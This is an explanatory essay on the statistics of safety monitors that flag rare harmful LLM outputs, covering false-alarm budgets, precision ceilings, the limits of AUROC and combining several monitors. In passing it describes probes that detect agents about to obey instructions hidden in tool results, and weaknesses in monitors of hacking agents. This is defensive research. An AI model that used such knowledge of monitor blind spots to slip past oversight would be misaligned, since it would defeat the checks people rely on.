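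A budget is better when the costs are unknown or, as Feng and colleagues put it, "difficult or immoral" to assign. It also suits an operator who has a fixed number of reviewers or has promised users that wrongful blocks will be rare. The operator can set the budget without estimating the base rate.

When we know how much false positives and misses each matter, though, fixing the false-positive rate in advance usually leads to a worse cutoff. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) gives an example with two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. A false-positive rate of 5% leaves a miss rate of 36%, and the two add up to 0.41. If both errors matter equally, the best cutoff makes each rate 16%, which lowers the sum to 0.32.

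Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored text as a model wrote it. They used labelled examples to choose a threshold that would keep the false-alarm rate within a set budget. On two collections of harmful and harmless conversations, the rate stayed within budget. Recall was close to 100% with a classifier trained for the task, but below 80% with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. In one experiment, on mathematical reasoning, the budgets ranged from 5% to 50%. Even 5% would be far too high for rare harm. In the running example, it would allow about 50,000 false flags, and precision could not exceed 0.2% (arithmetic).

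Tight budgets take a lot of data to set. An operator who picks the threshold that flags exactly 5% of a harmless sample may well exceed 5% on new outputs, because the sample is only a sample. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set any threshold with 95% confidence of staying within a budget α:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

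For a 5% budget, this is 59 cases. For a 0.01% budget, roughly what 50% precision requires in the running example, it is about 30,000 (arithmetic).

Even with enough data, the monitor may catch nothing at the chosen threshold. Gao tested classifiers that read an AI agent's internal activations and predict whether it will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's result. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the threshold for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two others had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but raised them in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao had planned on at least 40 unsafe cases and so considers the test too small to be conclusive.

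If reviewers handle whole tasks, the false-alarm budget also has to be set per task rather than per attempt. When a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt and the attempts are independent, a task with ten attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Can low precision be right?

Suppose that reviewing an output costs $5, and that reviewing a harmful one prevents $500,000 of damage. A review is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1 in 100,000 ($5/$500,000). In the running example, the monitor with 0.94% precision would flag 10,094 outputs, which would cost about $50,000 to review. If the reviewers recognised every harmful output among them, they would prevent $47.5 million of damage, even though about 99 out of 100 flags were false. Each unflagged output has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being harmful, so reviewing them too would cost more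 than it saved.

*Removable Defects* (2026), which discusses when an automated system should escalate a decision instead of acting, argues that the same detector should flag more as the stakes rise. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". But setting the threshold this way requires accurate cost estimates. If a miss cost $500 instead of $500,000, the threshold would be 1%, and the same monitor would lose money.

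The opposing view is that too many false alarms make a monitor useless, as Axelsson feared for intrusion detection. *ScopeJudge* (2026) raises a similar concern about monitors that check hacking agents' actions before they run. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent carries it out, while a false flag only sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. But enough false flags risk "approval fatigue". The paper recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and another that raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply.

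The two sides disagree about whether the cost of a false flag stays the same as the number of flags grows. The Bayes rule treats this cost as fixed. If false flags tire reviewers, each one also makes them a little less likely to recognise true flags, and the $5 cost doesn't include that loss.

In the running example, reviewer fatigue would have to be severe to make the looser monitor worse than a stricter one. A stricter monitor with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces only 150 flags, of which 50 are true. Even if reviewers recognise all 50, the looser monitor is still better as long as they recognise more than about 53% (50/95) of the 95 harmful outputs among its 10,094 flags. Fatigue that severe is possible, but a precision of 1% doesn't by itself make a monitor useless when misses are this serious and a false flag takes only a few minutes to review.

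### Blocking, reviewing and reporting

Low precision is harder to justify when a flag does more than send an output to a person for review. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains that in decision theory, the decisions are the actions that follow from a system's output, and there can be more of them than there are classes. One monitor can therefore have a low threshold for review, a higher one for blocking and a much higher one for reporting a user to the police.

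In an early example, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) assumed in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* that blocking a legitimate email was λ times as bad as letting spam through, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). They set λ according to what happened to blocked messages. If the filter deleted them, λ was 999 and the threshold was 0.999. If it returned them and asked the sender to resend them to a private address, λ was 9, or 1 if the recipient didn't mind the extra work for the sender.

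The test set had 1,099 messages, 44% of them spam. Errors were weighted so that blocking a legitimate message counted λ times as much as letting a spam message through. At λ = 1, the best filter had a precision of 97% and cut the total weighted error to about a fifth of what it would be with no filter. At λ = 999, the best filter had a precision of 98.8%, but its weighted error was nearly seven times that of having no filter. These figures imply that it blocked about three legitimate messages. The filter was also overconfident, because it rated every message it blocked as at least 99.9% likely to be spam, but 1.2% of them were legitimate.

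When a monitor blocks a chatbot's reply by mistake, a user with a legitimate question gets no answer, and no one reviews the decision. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that sells such filters, warns that they are especially likely to block medical and legal discussions by mistake, because these superficially resemble harmful ones. But blocking can stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it, which a review the next day cannot do.

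Reporting a user to the police can do much more damage when the flag is false. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees read them, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Eight months later, the user became the suspect in a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI defended its high threshold, saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

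OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it would now report the account, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The province has sued the company for failing to warn the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects that more reporting will lead to more innocent people being flagged. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child pornography flagged parents who had photographed their child in the bathtub.

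The shooting shows how much harm a miss can do, but one miss doesn't prove that the threshold was too high, since any threshold short of reporting everyone will miss someone. Judging the threshold requires knowing how many other users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the precision of those referrals is unknown.

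## How does overlap between scores limit precision?

A threshold can give perfect precision and recall only if every harmful output scores above every harmless one. Real scores overlap, so how much a stricter threshold can raise precision depends on how far apart the two groups are and how quickly each group's scores become rarer near the top of the scale.

### Two bell curves

In the simplest model, harmless scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful scores follow the same curve, moved up by a distance d, the *separation*. With the threshold at t,

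FPR = Φ(−t)

recall = Φ(d − t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

We can also convert a monitor's AUROC back into the separation, d, that it would have under this model. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives d as √2 times the z-score of the AUROC.

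A monitor with d = 3 has an AUROC of 0.983. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, propose calling AUROC values from 0.95 to 0.99 "very strong". To catch 80 of the 100 harmful outputs in the running example, the monitor needs a threshold of about 2.16. About 1.5% of harmless outputs also score that high, which produces about 15,400 false flags and a precision of 0.5%.

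The Bayes threshold that treats false alarms and missed harmful outputs as equally bad is much higher, at about 4.57, where the likelihood ratio reaches 9,999. Only two or three harmless outputs in the million score above it, and precision is about 70%, but the monitor catches only 6 of the 100 harmful outputs.

The separation d would have to be about 4.6 to get both 80% recall and 50% precision. The table shows precision at 80% recall for different values of d. These figures and the others for the running example below come from arithmetic.

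| Separation d | AUROC | False flags at 80% recall | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | about 123,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.983 | about 15,400 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.998 | about 790 | 9% |
| 4.62 | 0.9995 | about 80 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | about 16 | 83% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the AUROC rises by less than 0.02 and precision rises about a hundredfold.

### Can a stricter threshold rescue precision?

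With two equal bell curves, it always can, if the operator is willing to miss enough. The likelihood ratio of a score x is

likelihood ratio = exp(d·x − d²/2)

At d = 3, raising the threshold by one standard deviation multiplies this ratio by e³, or about 20. The ratio has no upper limit, so a high enough threshold can reach any precision below 100%.

That depends on the shape of the curves far from their centers. The logistic distribution is also a symmetrical bell, but it thins out more slowly at the ends. If harmless scores follow a standard logistic distribution and harmful scores follow the same one moved up by δ, then

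FPR = 1/(1 + e^t)

recall = 1/(1 + e^(t − δ))

When the threshold t is large, the false-positive rate is close to e^(−t) and recall is close to e^(δ − t). Raising the threshold further shrinks both by nearly the same factor, so the ratio of recall to false-positive rate levels off, approaching e^δ but never exceeding it.

With δ = 5.6, which is about 3.1 standard deviations, the AUROC is again 0.983. But the likelihood ratio can't exceed e^5.6, or about 270, so precision can't exceed 270/(270 + 9,999), or 2.6%. The equal-cost rule requires a ratio of at least 9,999, so it never flags anything. The next table compares the two monitors at the same recall.

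| Recall | False flags, normal | Precision, normal | False flags, logistic | Precision, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 15,400 | 0.5% | about 14,600 | 0.5% |
| 50% | about 1,350 | 3.6% | about 3,680 | 1.3% |
| 20% | about 61 | 25% | about 920 | 2.1% |
| 6% | 2 or 3 | 70% | about 240 | 2.5% |
| 1% | less than 1 | 95% | about 37 | 2.6% |

At 80% recall, the two monitors perform equally well. If an operator then raises the threshold, the first monitor produces usable flags, but the second loses nearly all its recall and most of its flags are still false.

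The difference is visible on the ROC curve, whose slope is the likelihood ratio. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) states this relation for any pair of continuous score distributions. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left of the curve, where it starts vertically for two normal distributions with equal variance but at a slope of e^δ for two logistic ones.

The cap isn't peculiar to logistic scores. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026), a paper on credit ratings, proves a general version. If Λ is the highest likelihood ratio that the available evidence can provide, then

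highest possible precision = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

The proof assumes that harmless outputs can get any score that harmful ones can. If some range of scores contained only harmful outputs, flagging just that range would give 100% precision.

### Telling the two models apart

Ordinary test data are unlikely to show a developer which kind of tail a monitor's scores have. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, compared the ROC curves that various measures of accuracy imply. He found the normal and logistic curves so similar that only exceptionally reliable data from a large number of observations could distinguish them. He added that the curves diverge at the edges of the plot, where there are usually too few observations to measure anything.

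A decade later, Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, called the logistic model a "close cousin" of the normal one and saw no obvious statistical advantage in either. That seems right for the medical tests he had in mind. The two monitors above differ in recall by at most three percentage points at any false-positive rate of 1% or higher. At 0.1%, however, the normal monitor catches 46% of harmful outputs and the logistic one 21%. At 0.01%, roughly the rate that 50% precision requires in the running example, the figures are 24% and 3%. When harm is rare, the operator has to work at these very low false-positive rates, which mattered much less for those medical tests.

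A histogram of the raw scores doesn't help much either. Hanley showed that stretching the scale makes many pairs of distributions nearly normal, even when they look nothing like bell curves. Stretching keeps the outputs in the same order, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. Precision depends on how the harmful and harmless distributions compare at the highest scores, whatever the scale.

Recalibrating a monitor's scores may make its probabilities more accurate, but it can't raise the limit that overlap places on precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on risk assessment in American courts, proves that any recalibration that keeps the scores in order leaves the likelihood ratio of a flag unchanged at every threshold.

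Pollanen examines tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offense if released before trial. Typically, 2% to 5% of defendants are re-arrested for a violent offense. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and the published evidence suggests that current tools reach 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending in data from a Florida county. Its precision there was 47% because the study defined reoffending more broadly, with a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

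Pollanen calls this shortfall a wall, but the ratios of 2 to 6 describe the thresholds now in use, and a stricter threshold might do better. Pollanen acknowledges this for another tool, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.66, but says the necessary cutoff would flag very few people and miss most offenders. Under the model of two equal bell curves, a tool with an AUROC of 0.65 would catch only about one violent reoffender in a billion at that cutoff. A stricter threshold therefore has no practical use for a tool that weak, but for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.983, it can raise precision from 2.6% to 70%.

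### When higher scores are less suspicious

So far, a higher score has always been at least as strong evidence of harm as a lower one. This is no longer true if harmless scores are more widely spread than harmful ones. That might happen if harmful outputs of a certain kind all look much alike, while harmless outputs vary widely and some of the odd ones get extreme scores.

Suppose harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before, but harmful scores have mean 2.37 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. The general formula for two normal distributions, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, is

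AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₀² + σ₁²))

which gives 0.983 once more. As the threshold rises, precision climbs to a peak of about 0.8%, at a threshold of 2.9 and a recall of 14%. Then it falls. At a threshold of 3.5, the monitor raises about 234 flags, of which one is true, and precision is 0.5%. At 4, it is below 0.2%. A score of 5 has a likelihood ratio of about one half, so it is mild evidence that the output is harmless.

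Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would make this monitor worse. Gneiting and Vogel prove that three conditions are equivalent: the ROC curve is concave (it bends only one way), the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and the posterior probability never falls as the score rises. Two normal distributions meet these conditions only if their standard deviations are equal.

One remedy, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is to rank outputs by likelihood ratio instead of by score. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, recommend building the ROC curve from that ranking. In this example, the operator would flag outputs with scores around 3.2, where the likelihood ratio peaks at 85, but not those with the very highest scores. Gneiting and Vogel describe a cruder method that merges neighboring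 scores wherever the observed share of harm falls as the score rises. Neither method would make this monitor precise, because a likelihood ratio of 85 corresponds to a precision of only 0.8%. Both also require enough harmful examples near the top of the scale to estimate how the share of harm changes there.

Precision is much higher in the opposite case, where harmful scores are spread more widely than harmless ones. If they were spread twice as widely, with the AUROC still at 0.983, the monitor could catch half of the harmful outputs at a precision of 98%. Swets and Hanley both report that in psychological and medical data, the group to be detected usually has the wider spread. One has to measure whether the scores of language model monitors follow the same pattern.

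### Harmless outputs that score like harmful ones

A small group of *hard negatives*, harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones, can do as much damage as a bad tail. Suppose that a share ε of harmless outputs have exactly the same distribution of scores as harmful outputs. An example might be safety training material that describes an attack in order to prevent it. If FPR₀ is the false-positive rate on the other harmless outputs, the overall rate is

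FPR = (1 − ε)·FPR₀ + ε·recall

The second term falls only as fast as recall does. Even if a strict threshold eliminates the first term, the likelihood ratio of a flag can't exceed 1/ε, and precision can't exceed

π / (π + ε(1 − π))

which is close to π/(π + ε) when harm is rare. With ε = 0.1%, the running example contains 1,000 such outputs and 100 harmful ones. Any threshold catches the same share of each, so there are at least ten false flags for every true one, and precision stays at or below 9%. For it to reach 50%, there would have to be no more hard negatives than harmful outputs, which means at most 100 in a million.

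Adding these 1,000 outputs to the normal monitor with d = 3 hardly changes its precision at 80% recall, because they add 800 false flags to more than 15,000 existing ones. But at 6% recall, they lower precision from 70% to 9%. A test at a lenient threshold could therefore easily miss their effect.

Pollanen gives a similar example with people. Two groups of defendants have the same 3% rate of violent reoffending, and a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as prior arrests, has a recall of 62.4% in both. Police watch the second group more closely, so each marker appears in 35% of its harmless members, compared with 15% in the first group. The false-positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, so precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second. The case is invented, and it may overstate the gap somewhat because it assumes that the extra policing doesn't change violent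 offenders' records. A monitor that relies on alarming vocabulary could lose precision in the same way on writing about medicine or computer security, which is full of such words.

### Which ceilings can better evidence lift?

A score reduces a whole text to one number, so many different texts can get the same score. The likelihood ratio of that score is an average of the likelihood ratios of those texts, so it can't exceed the highest of them and may be far below it. The logistic monitor's 2.6% ceiling comes from how it scores the outputs. A second monitor that uses more of the information in the same million outputs might have no such ceiling.

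*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that some ceilings of this kind can be lifted. It tests classifiers of user prompts, not of outputs, on ToxicChat. Llama Guard's score caught 49.7% of toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 5.25% at 0.1%. A flag's likelihood ratio was therefore about 50 at the first threshold and about 53 at the second. Cutting false flags by a factor of ten reduced recall by nearly nine-tenths and barely improved precision.

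Hu and colleagues' own method, MULI, uses the language model that is about to answer the prompt. Models trained for safety often begin a refusal with a word like "Sorry", and such words tend to be more probable after a toxic prompt even when the model answers it. MULI combines the model's scores for all its possible first tokens (words or parts of words) into one number. On the same prompts, it caught 81.2% of the toxic ones at a false-positive rate of 1% and 42.5% at 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio rose from about 81 to about 425. The prompts clearly contained more evidence of toxicity than Llama Guard's score captured. Part of MULI's advantage over Llama Guard probably comes from training, because MULI was fitted to other prompts from ToxicChat, labelled in the same way.

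In their early experiments, coarse scoring alone limited recall. They had a model answer each prompt 100 times and used the share of refusals as the score. This was about 80% accurate on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, but recall at a false-positive rate of 1% was zero. The model seems to have refused some benign prompts all 100 times, which gave them the maximum score, so no threshold could exclude them and still flag anything. The model's score for "I" as the first word of its answer has no such maximum, and it caught 31% of toxic prompts at the same false-positive rate.

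Even a very good monitor's precision is also limited if the definition of harm depends on what the reader does with the text. The same instructions for mixing two chemicals could go to a teacher or to a poisoner, so identical texts can have different labels, and no monitor can tell them apart from the text alone. If one in ten copies of a text is harmful, a monitor that uses only the text can't flag those copies with a precision above 10%. The highest precision possible from text alone is the probability of harm given the text, for the texts where that probability is highest. Flagging less clearly harmful texts as well can increase recall, but it lowers precision.

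Evidence from outside the output, such as earlier messages showing that the reader is a teacher, may still help. But if people who know all the facts disagree about whether an output is harmful, a monitor has no further facts to detect, and only a clearer definition of harm can resolve the disagreement.

It is hard to tell how much of an observed ceiling is due to the text. Hu and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 6% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 64% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They attribute the difference to ToxicChat having many more ambiguous prompts, because the tool scored only 14.9% of its toxic prompts above 0.5, compared with 71.5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on the tool's own scores to identify ambiguous prompts. A prompt can get a middling score because it is unclear or because the tool classifies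 it poorly. MULI's much better result on ToxicChat suggests that the tool classified many of those prompts poorly.

### What AUROC leaves out

All the monitors in the next table have an AUROC of 0.983.

| Score distributions | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, harmless spread twice as wide as harmful | 8% | 0.6% |
| Logistic, equal spread | 21% | 1.3% |
| Normal, equal spread | 46% | 3.6% |
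| Normal, harmful spread twice as wide as harmless | 80% | 98% |

AUROC can't distinguish them because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight. The part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the total. In the running example, that part contains every threshold that could give a precision above 9%. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would flag more than a thousand harmless outputs, and in most cases hundreds of thousands.

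AUROC can even rank a less precise monitor above a more precise one. A monitor that is perfect except for the 1,000 hard negatives has an AUROC of 0.9995, slightly higher than the monitor with normally distributed scores and d = 4.62. Yet its precision can never exceed 9%, while the monitor with normal scores reaches 50% precision at 80% recall.

Writers in several fields have made this complaint. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) argues that because anomalies are sparse, usually only the region of low false-positive rates matters. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, notes that neither AUROC nor a popular substitute, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects the burden of false alarms by itself.

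*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues, by contrast, that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUROC correctly measures how well a model ranks cases, however rare the event is. On this view, how hard it is to get good precision and how serious errors are is a separate matter that needs separate measures of usefulness. The paper adds that measuring only part of the curve loses AUROC's simple interpretation and implicitly introduces assumptions about how serious errors are.

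This is a fair defense of AUROC, but it doesn't justify using AUROC to choose a monitor for rare harm. That choice depends on how well each monitor works at a strict threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure. Looking only at low false-positive rates does assume something about how bad false alarms are compared with missed harms, as does any limit on false alarms. But the assumption is reasonable for an operator who can't review 15,000 false flags, and it's better to state it openly.

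The usual alternative is to fix a low false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. Hu and colleagues do this at rates from 10% down to 0.01%, and suspect that recall at a very low rate is the measure most relevant to practice. They also plot the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports recall at rates of 1% and 3%, along with accuracy and AUROC. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, which makes the comparison fair.

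In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), an off-the-shelf safety classifier needed a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% to reach the recall that fine-tuned versions had at 1%. At that recall, fine-tuning removes 80% to 90% of the false flags an operator has to review.

However, the fixed false-positive rate has to suit the base rate. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings, gives the highest possible precision at a fixed false-positive rate. The formula is the one for hard negatives, with the false-positive rate in place of ε. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is more useful than AUROC, but in the running example at least 99% of the monitor's flags at that rate would still be false.

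Measuring recall at lower false-positive rates takes as many harmless examples as setting a tight budget does. Hu and colleagues had 4,721 benign prompts in their ToxicChat test, so a rate of 0.1% allows four false flags and a rate of 0.01% allows none. Their recall figure for 0.01% is therefore the share of toxic prompts that scored above every benign one, so a single unusual benign prompt could change it a lot.

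Precision may remain very uncertain even when a test produces no false flags. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, found no false positives in three of its English categories, including romance scams and app fraud. It therefore calculates precision from the upper end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate. By Gao's formula, a monitor that raised no false flags on 300 harmless outputs could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1% (arithmetic). With perfect recall, its precision in the running example could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

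## Do more independent attributes raise precision?

When one score doesn't separate harmful outputs from harmless ones well enough, an operator can add more evidence. An *attribute* is any measured property of an output that serves as evidence of harm, such as a second classifier's score or the presence of a certain phrase. Extra attributes can greatly raise precision, but some ways of combining them lower it.

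### Two kinds of independence

Two attributes are independent in the ordinary sense if knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. Useful attributes usually aren't independent in this sense, because harmful outputs tend to score high on both. The calculations below instead assume *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether the output is harmful, knowing one attribute doesn't help us predict the other.

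*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) illustrates the difference with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is home 60% of the time after 6 pm and 20% of the time before 6 pm. The dog barks 10% of the time when she is home and 60% of the time when she is out. The dog barks more before 6 pm because Carol is out more then, but the hour doesn't help predict the barking once we know whether she is home. The hour and the barking are therefore separate pieces of evidence about Carol. If half of all observations are from after 6 pm, the probability that she is home starts at 40%. Learning that it is after 6 pm raises the probability to 60%, as does learning that the dog is silent. Learning both raises it to 77%.

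In the running example, two monitors that each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would each flag 10,089 of the million outputs. If their flags are conditionally independent, both flag the same 181 outputs, of which 81 are harmful, so precision on those outputs is 45%, compared with 0.9% for either monitor alone. If their flags were independent in the ordinary sense, both would flag only about 102 of the same outputs. (These figures are calculated, as are the others for the running example below.)

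### Adding up evidence

Under conditional independence, the likelihood ratios of the attributes multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. He recounts in *Weight of Evidence* that Alan Turing used the idea to break codes in the Second World War and named its unit the ban, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of ten. A tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, is about the smallest amount of evidence that a person can notice.

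The running example starts at −40 decibans because the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A flag from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate adds 19.5. One flag leaves the total at about −20. Two bring it to about −1, or nearly even odds, and three bring it to about +19, or odds of 73 to 1. A monitor that doesn't flag the output subtracts 10.

A classifier that works this way is called *naive Bayes*. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012) defines it as a classifier that adds the weights of all the attributes to the prior log-odds and compares the total with a threshold. For example, requiring a 90% probability of harm sets the threshold at 9.5 decibans.

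Good notes that the weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. For a monitor of rare harm, independence among harmless outputs matters more. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless outputs will both flag 0.01% of them only if their errors on those outputs are independent. The next section covers whether this holds for real monitors.

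Turing also found that the average likelihood ratio in favor of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. So at most 1 in 9,999 harmless outputs can have a likelihood ratio of 9,999 or more, or the average would exceed 1. If the weights are correct, an operator who flags outputs with even or better odds of being harmful should expect at most 100 false flags in the running example, however poor the attributes are. Poor attributes make the operator miss more harmful outputs.

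### The square-root rule

Suppose that each attribute follows the two equal bell curves of the last section, with separation d. The natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio at a score x is d·x − d²/2. For n such attributes, the total is

d·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − n·d²/2

so the monitor only needs the sum of the scores. Among harmless outputs, the sum has a mean of 0. Among harmful ones, its mean is n·d. Variances of independent scores add, so the standard deviation is √n in both groups. The separation of the combined score is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation:

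combined separation = n·d/√n = d√n

An attribute with d = 1 has an AUROC of only 0.76. The last section showed that 80% recall and 50% precision require a separation of about 4.62. The square of 4.62 is 21.3, so reaching that separation takes 22 independent attributes with d = 1.

| Attributes with d = 1 | Combined separation | False flags at 80% recall | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
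| 1 | 1 | about 437,000 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 2 | about 123,000 | 0.06% |
| 9 | 3 | about 15,400 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 4 | about 790 | 9% |
| 22 | 4.69 | about 59 | 57% |
| 25 | 5 | about 16 | 83% |
| 36 | 6 | less than 1 | 99.8% |

Each added attribute increases separation by less than the one before. The first provides a separation of 1, the second adds 0.41 and the 22nd adds 0.11. Doubling the separation takes four times as many attributes.

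Precision follows a different pattern, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Going from 4 attributes to 9 multiplies precision by about 8, and going from 9 to 16 multiplies it by about 18. The gains shrink only once most flags are correct. An operator who added nine attributes and saw precision reach 0.5% might give up, although another thirteen would raise it above 50%.

If the attributes differ in strength, their squared separations add:

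combined separation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

One attribute with d = 3 therefore raises precision as much as nine with d = 1. If an operator already has a monitor with d = 3, adding an attribute with d = 1 raises precision at 80% recall from 0.5% to 0.8%. Adding a second monitor with d = 3 instead raises it to 19%.

Independent attributes can also raise the limits on precision described in the last section. The likelihood ratio of the monitor with logistic scores could never exceed about 270, which limited its precision to 2.6%. Two such monitors with conditionally independent scores could reach a combined likelihood ratio of 270 × 270, or about 73,000, which raises the limit to 88%. A second monitor doesn't give the same benefit for hard negatives that both monitors wrongly flag, because then the monitors' errors aren't independent.

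### Any, all or most

Many monitors only report whether they flagged an output, so an operator who combines them has to decide how many flags are enough. In medicine, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the two simplest rules "believe the positive", where any positive result counts, and "believe the negative", where every result must be positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) describes the use of both rules in surveys of past Covid-19 infection. A national survey in Slovenia required two positive tests, while a survey in Santiago, Chile, accepted a positive result on any of four tests.

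The choice of rule greatly affects precision when the target is rare. The next table applies the rules to three conditionally independent monitors, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Rule | Harmful outputs flagged (of 100) | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Any of the three flags | 99.9 | about 29,700 | 0.3% |
| At least two flag | 97.2 | about 298 | 25% |
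| All three flag | 72.9 | about 1 | 99% |

The same three monitors give a precision of 0.3% or 99%, depending on the rule for combining their flags. Requiring two flags catches more harm than using one monitor and raises about 1/34 as many false flags.

Sorting the outputs by their number of flags shows why. Outputs with three flags have a 99% probability of being harmful, and those with exactly two have a 7.6% probability. Those with exactly one have a probability of 0.009%, slightly lower than that of an output picked at random, because the two monitors that didn't flag the output provide stronger evidence than the one that did. The "any" rule adds all 29,400 of these single-flag outputs to the review queue, and fewer than three of them are harmful.

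Whether to require two flags or three depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Outputs with exactly two flags include 24.3 harmful ones and 297 harmless ones, so flagging them is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false flag. Also flagging outputs with a single flag would be worthwhile only if a miss were nearly 11,000 times as bad.

Two monitors are too few for a majority rule. Böttcher and colleagues note that there are 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into one. If both tests are better than guessing, only "both", "either" and using one test alone are worth considering, because every other rule worsens recall or the false-positive rate without improving the other. They assume conditional independence here, as medical studies commonly do.

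Some limits hold even when errors are correlated. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-positive rate when either test can flag an output can't exceed the sum of the two tests' rates, and recall when both must flag it can't fall below the sum of their recalls minus 1. If two monitors each have 90% recall, requiring both to flag an output therefore still catches at least 80% of harmful outputs. There is no similar guarantee for precision, because if the two monitors raise exactly the same false flags, requiring both removes none of them.

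### When does one more attribute help?

Suppose that a monitor already raises T true flags and F false ones, and an operator adds an attribute with "or". The attribute contributes t new true flags and f new false ones among outputs that the monitor had not flagged. The new precision is

(T + t) / (T + t + F + f)

The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision, T/(T + F), and the precision of the added flags, t/(t + f), so it exceeds the old precision only if the added flags are more precise than the existing ones.

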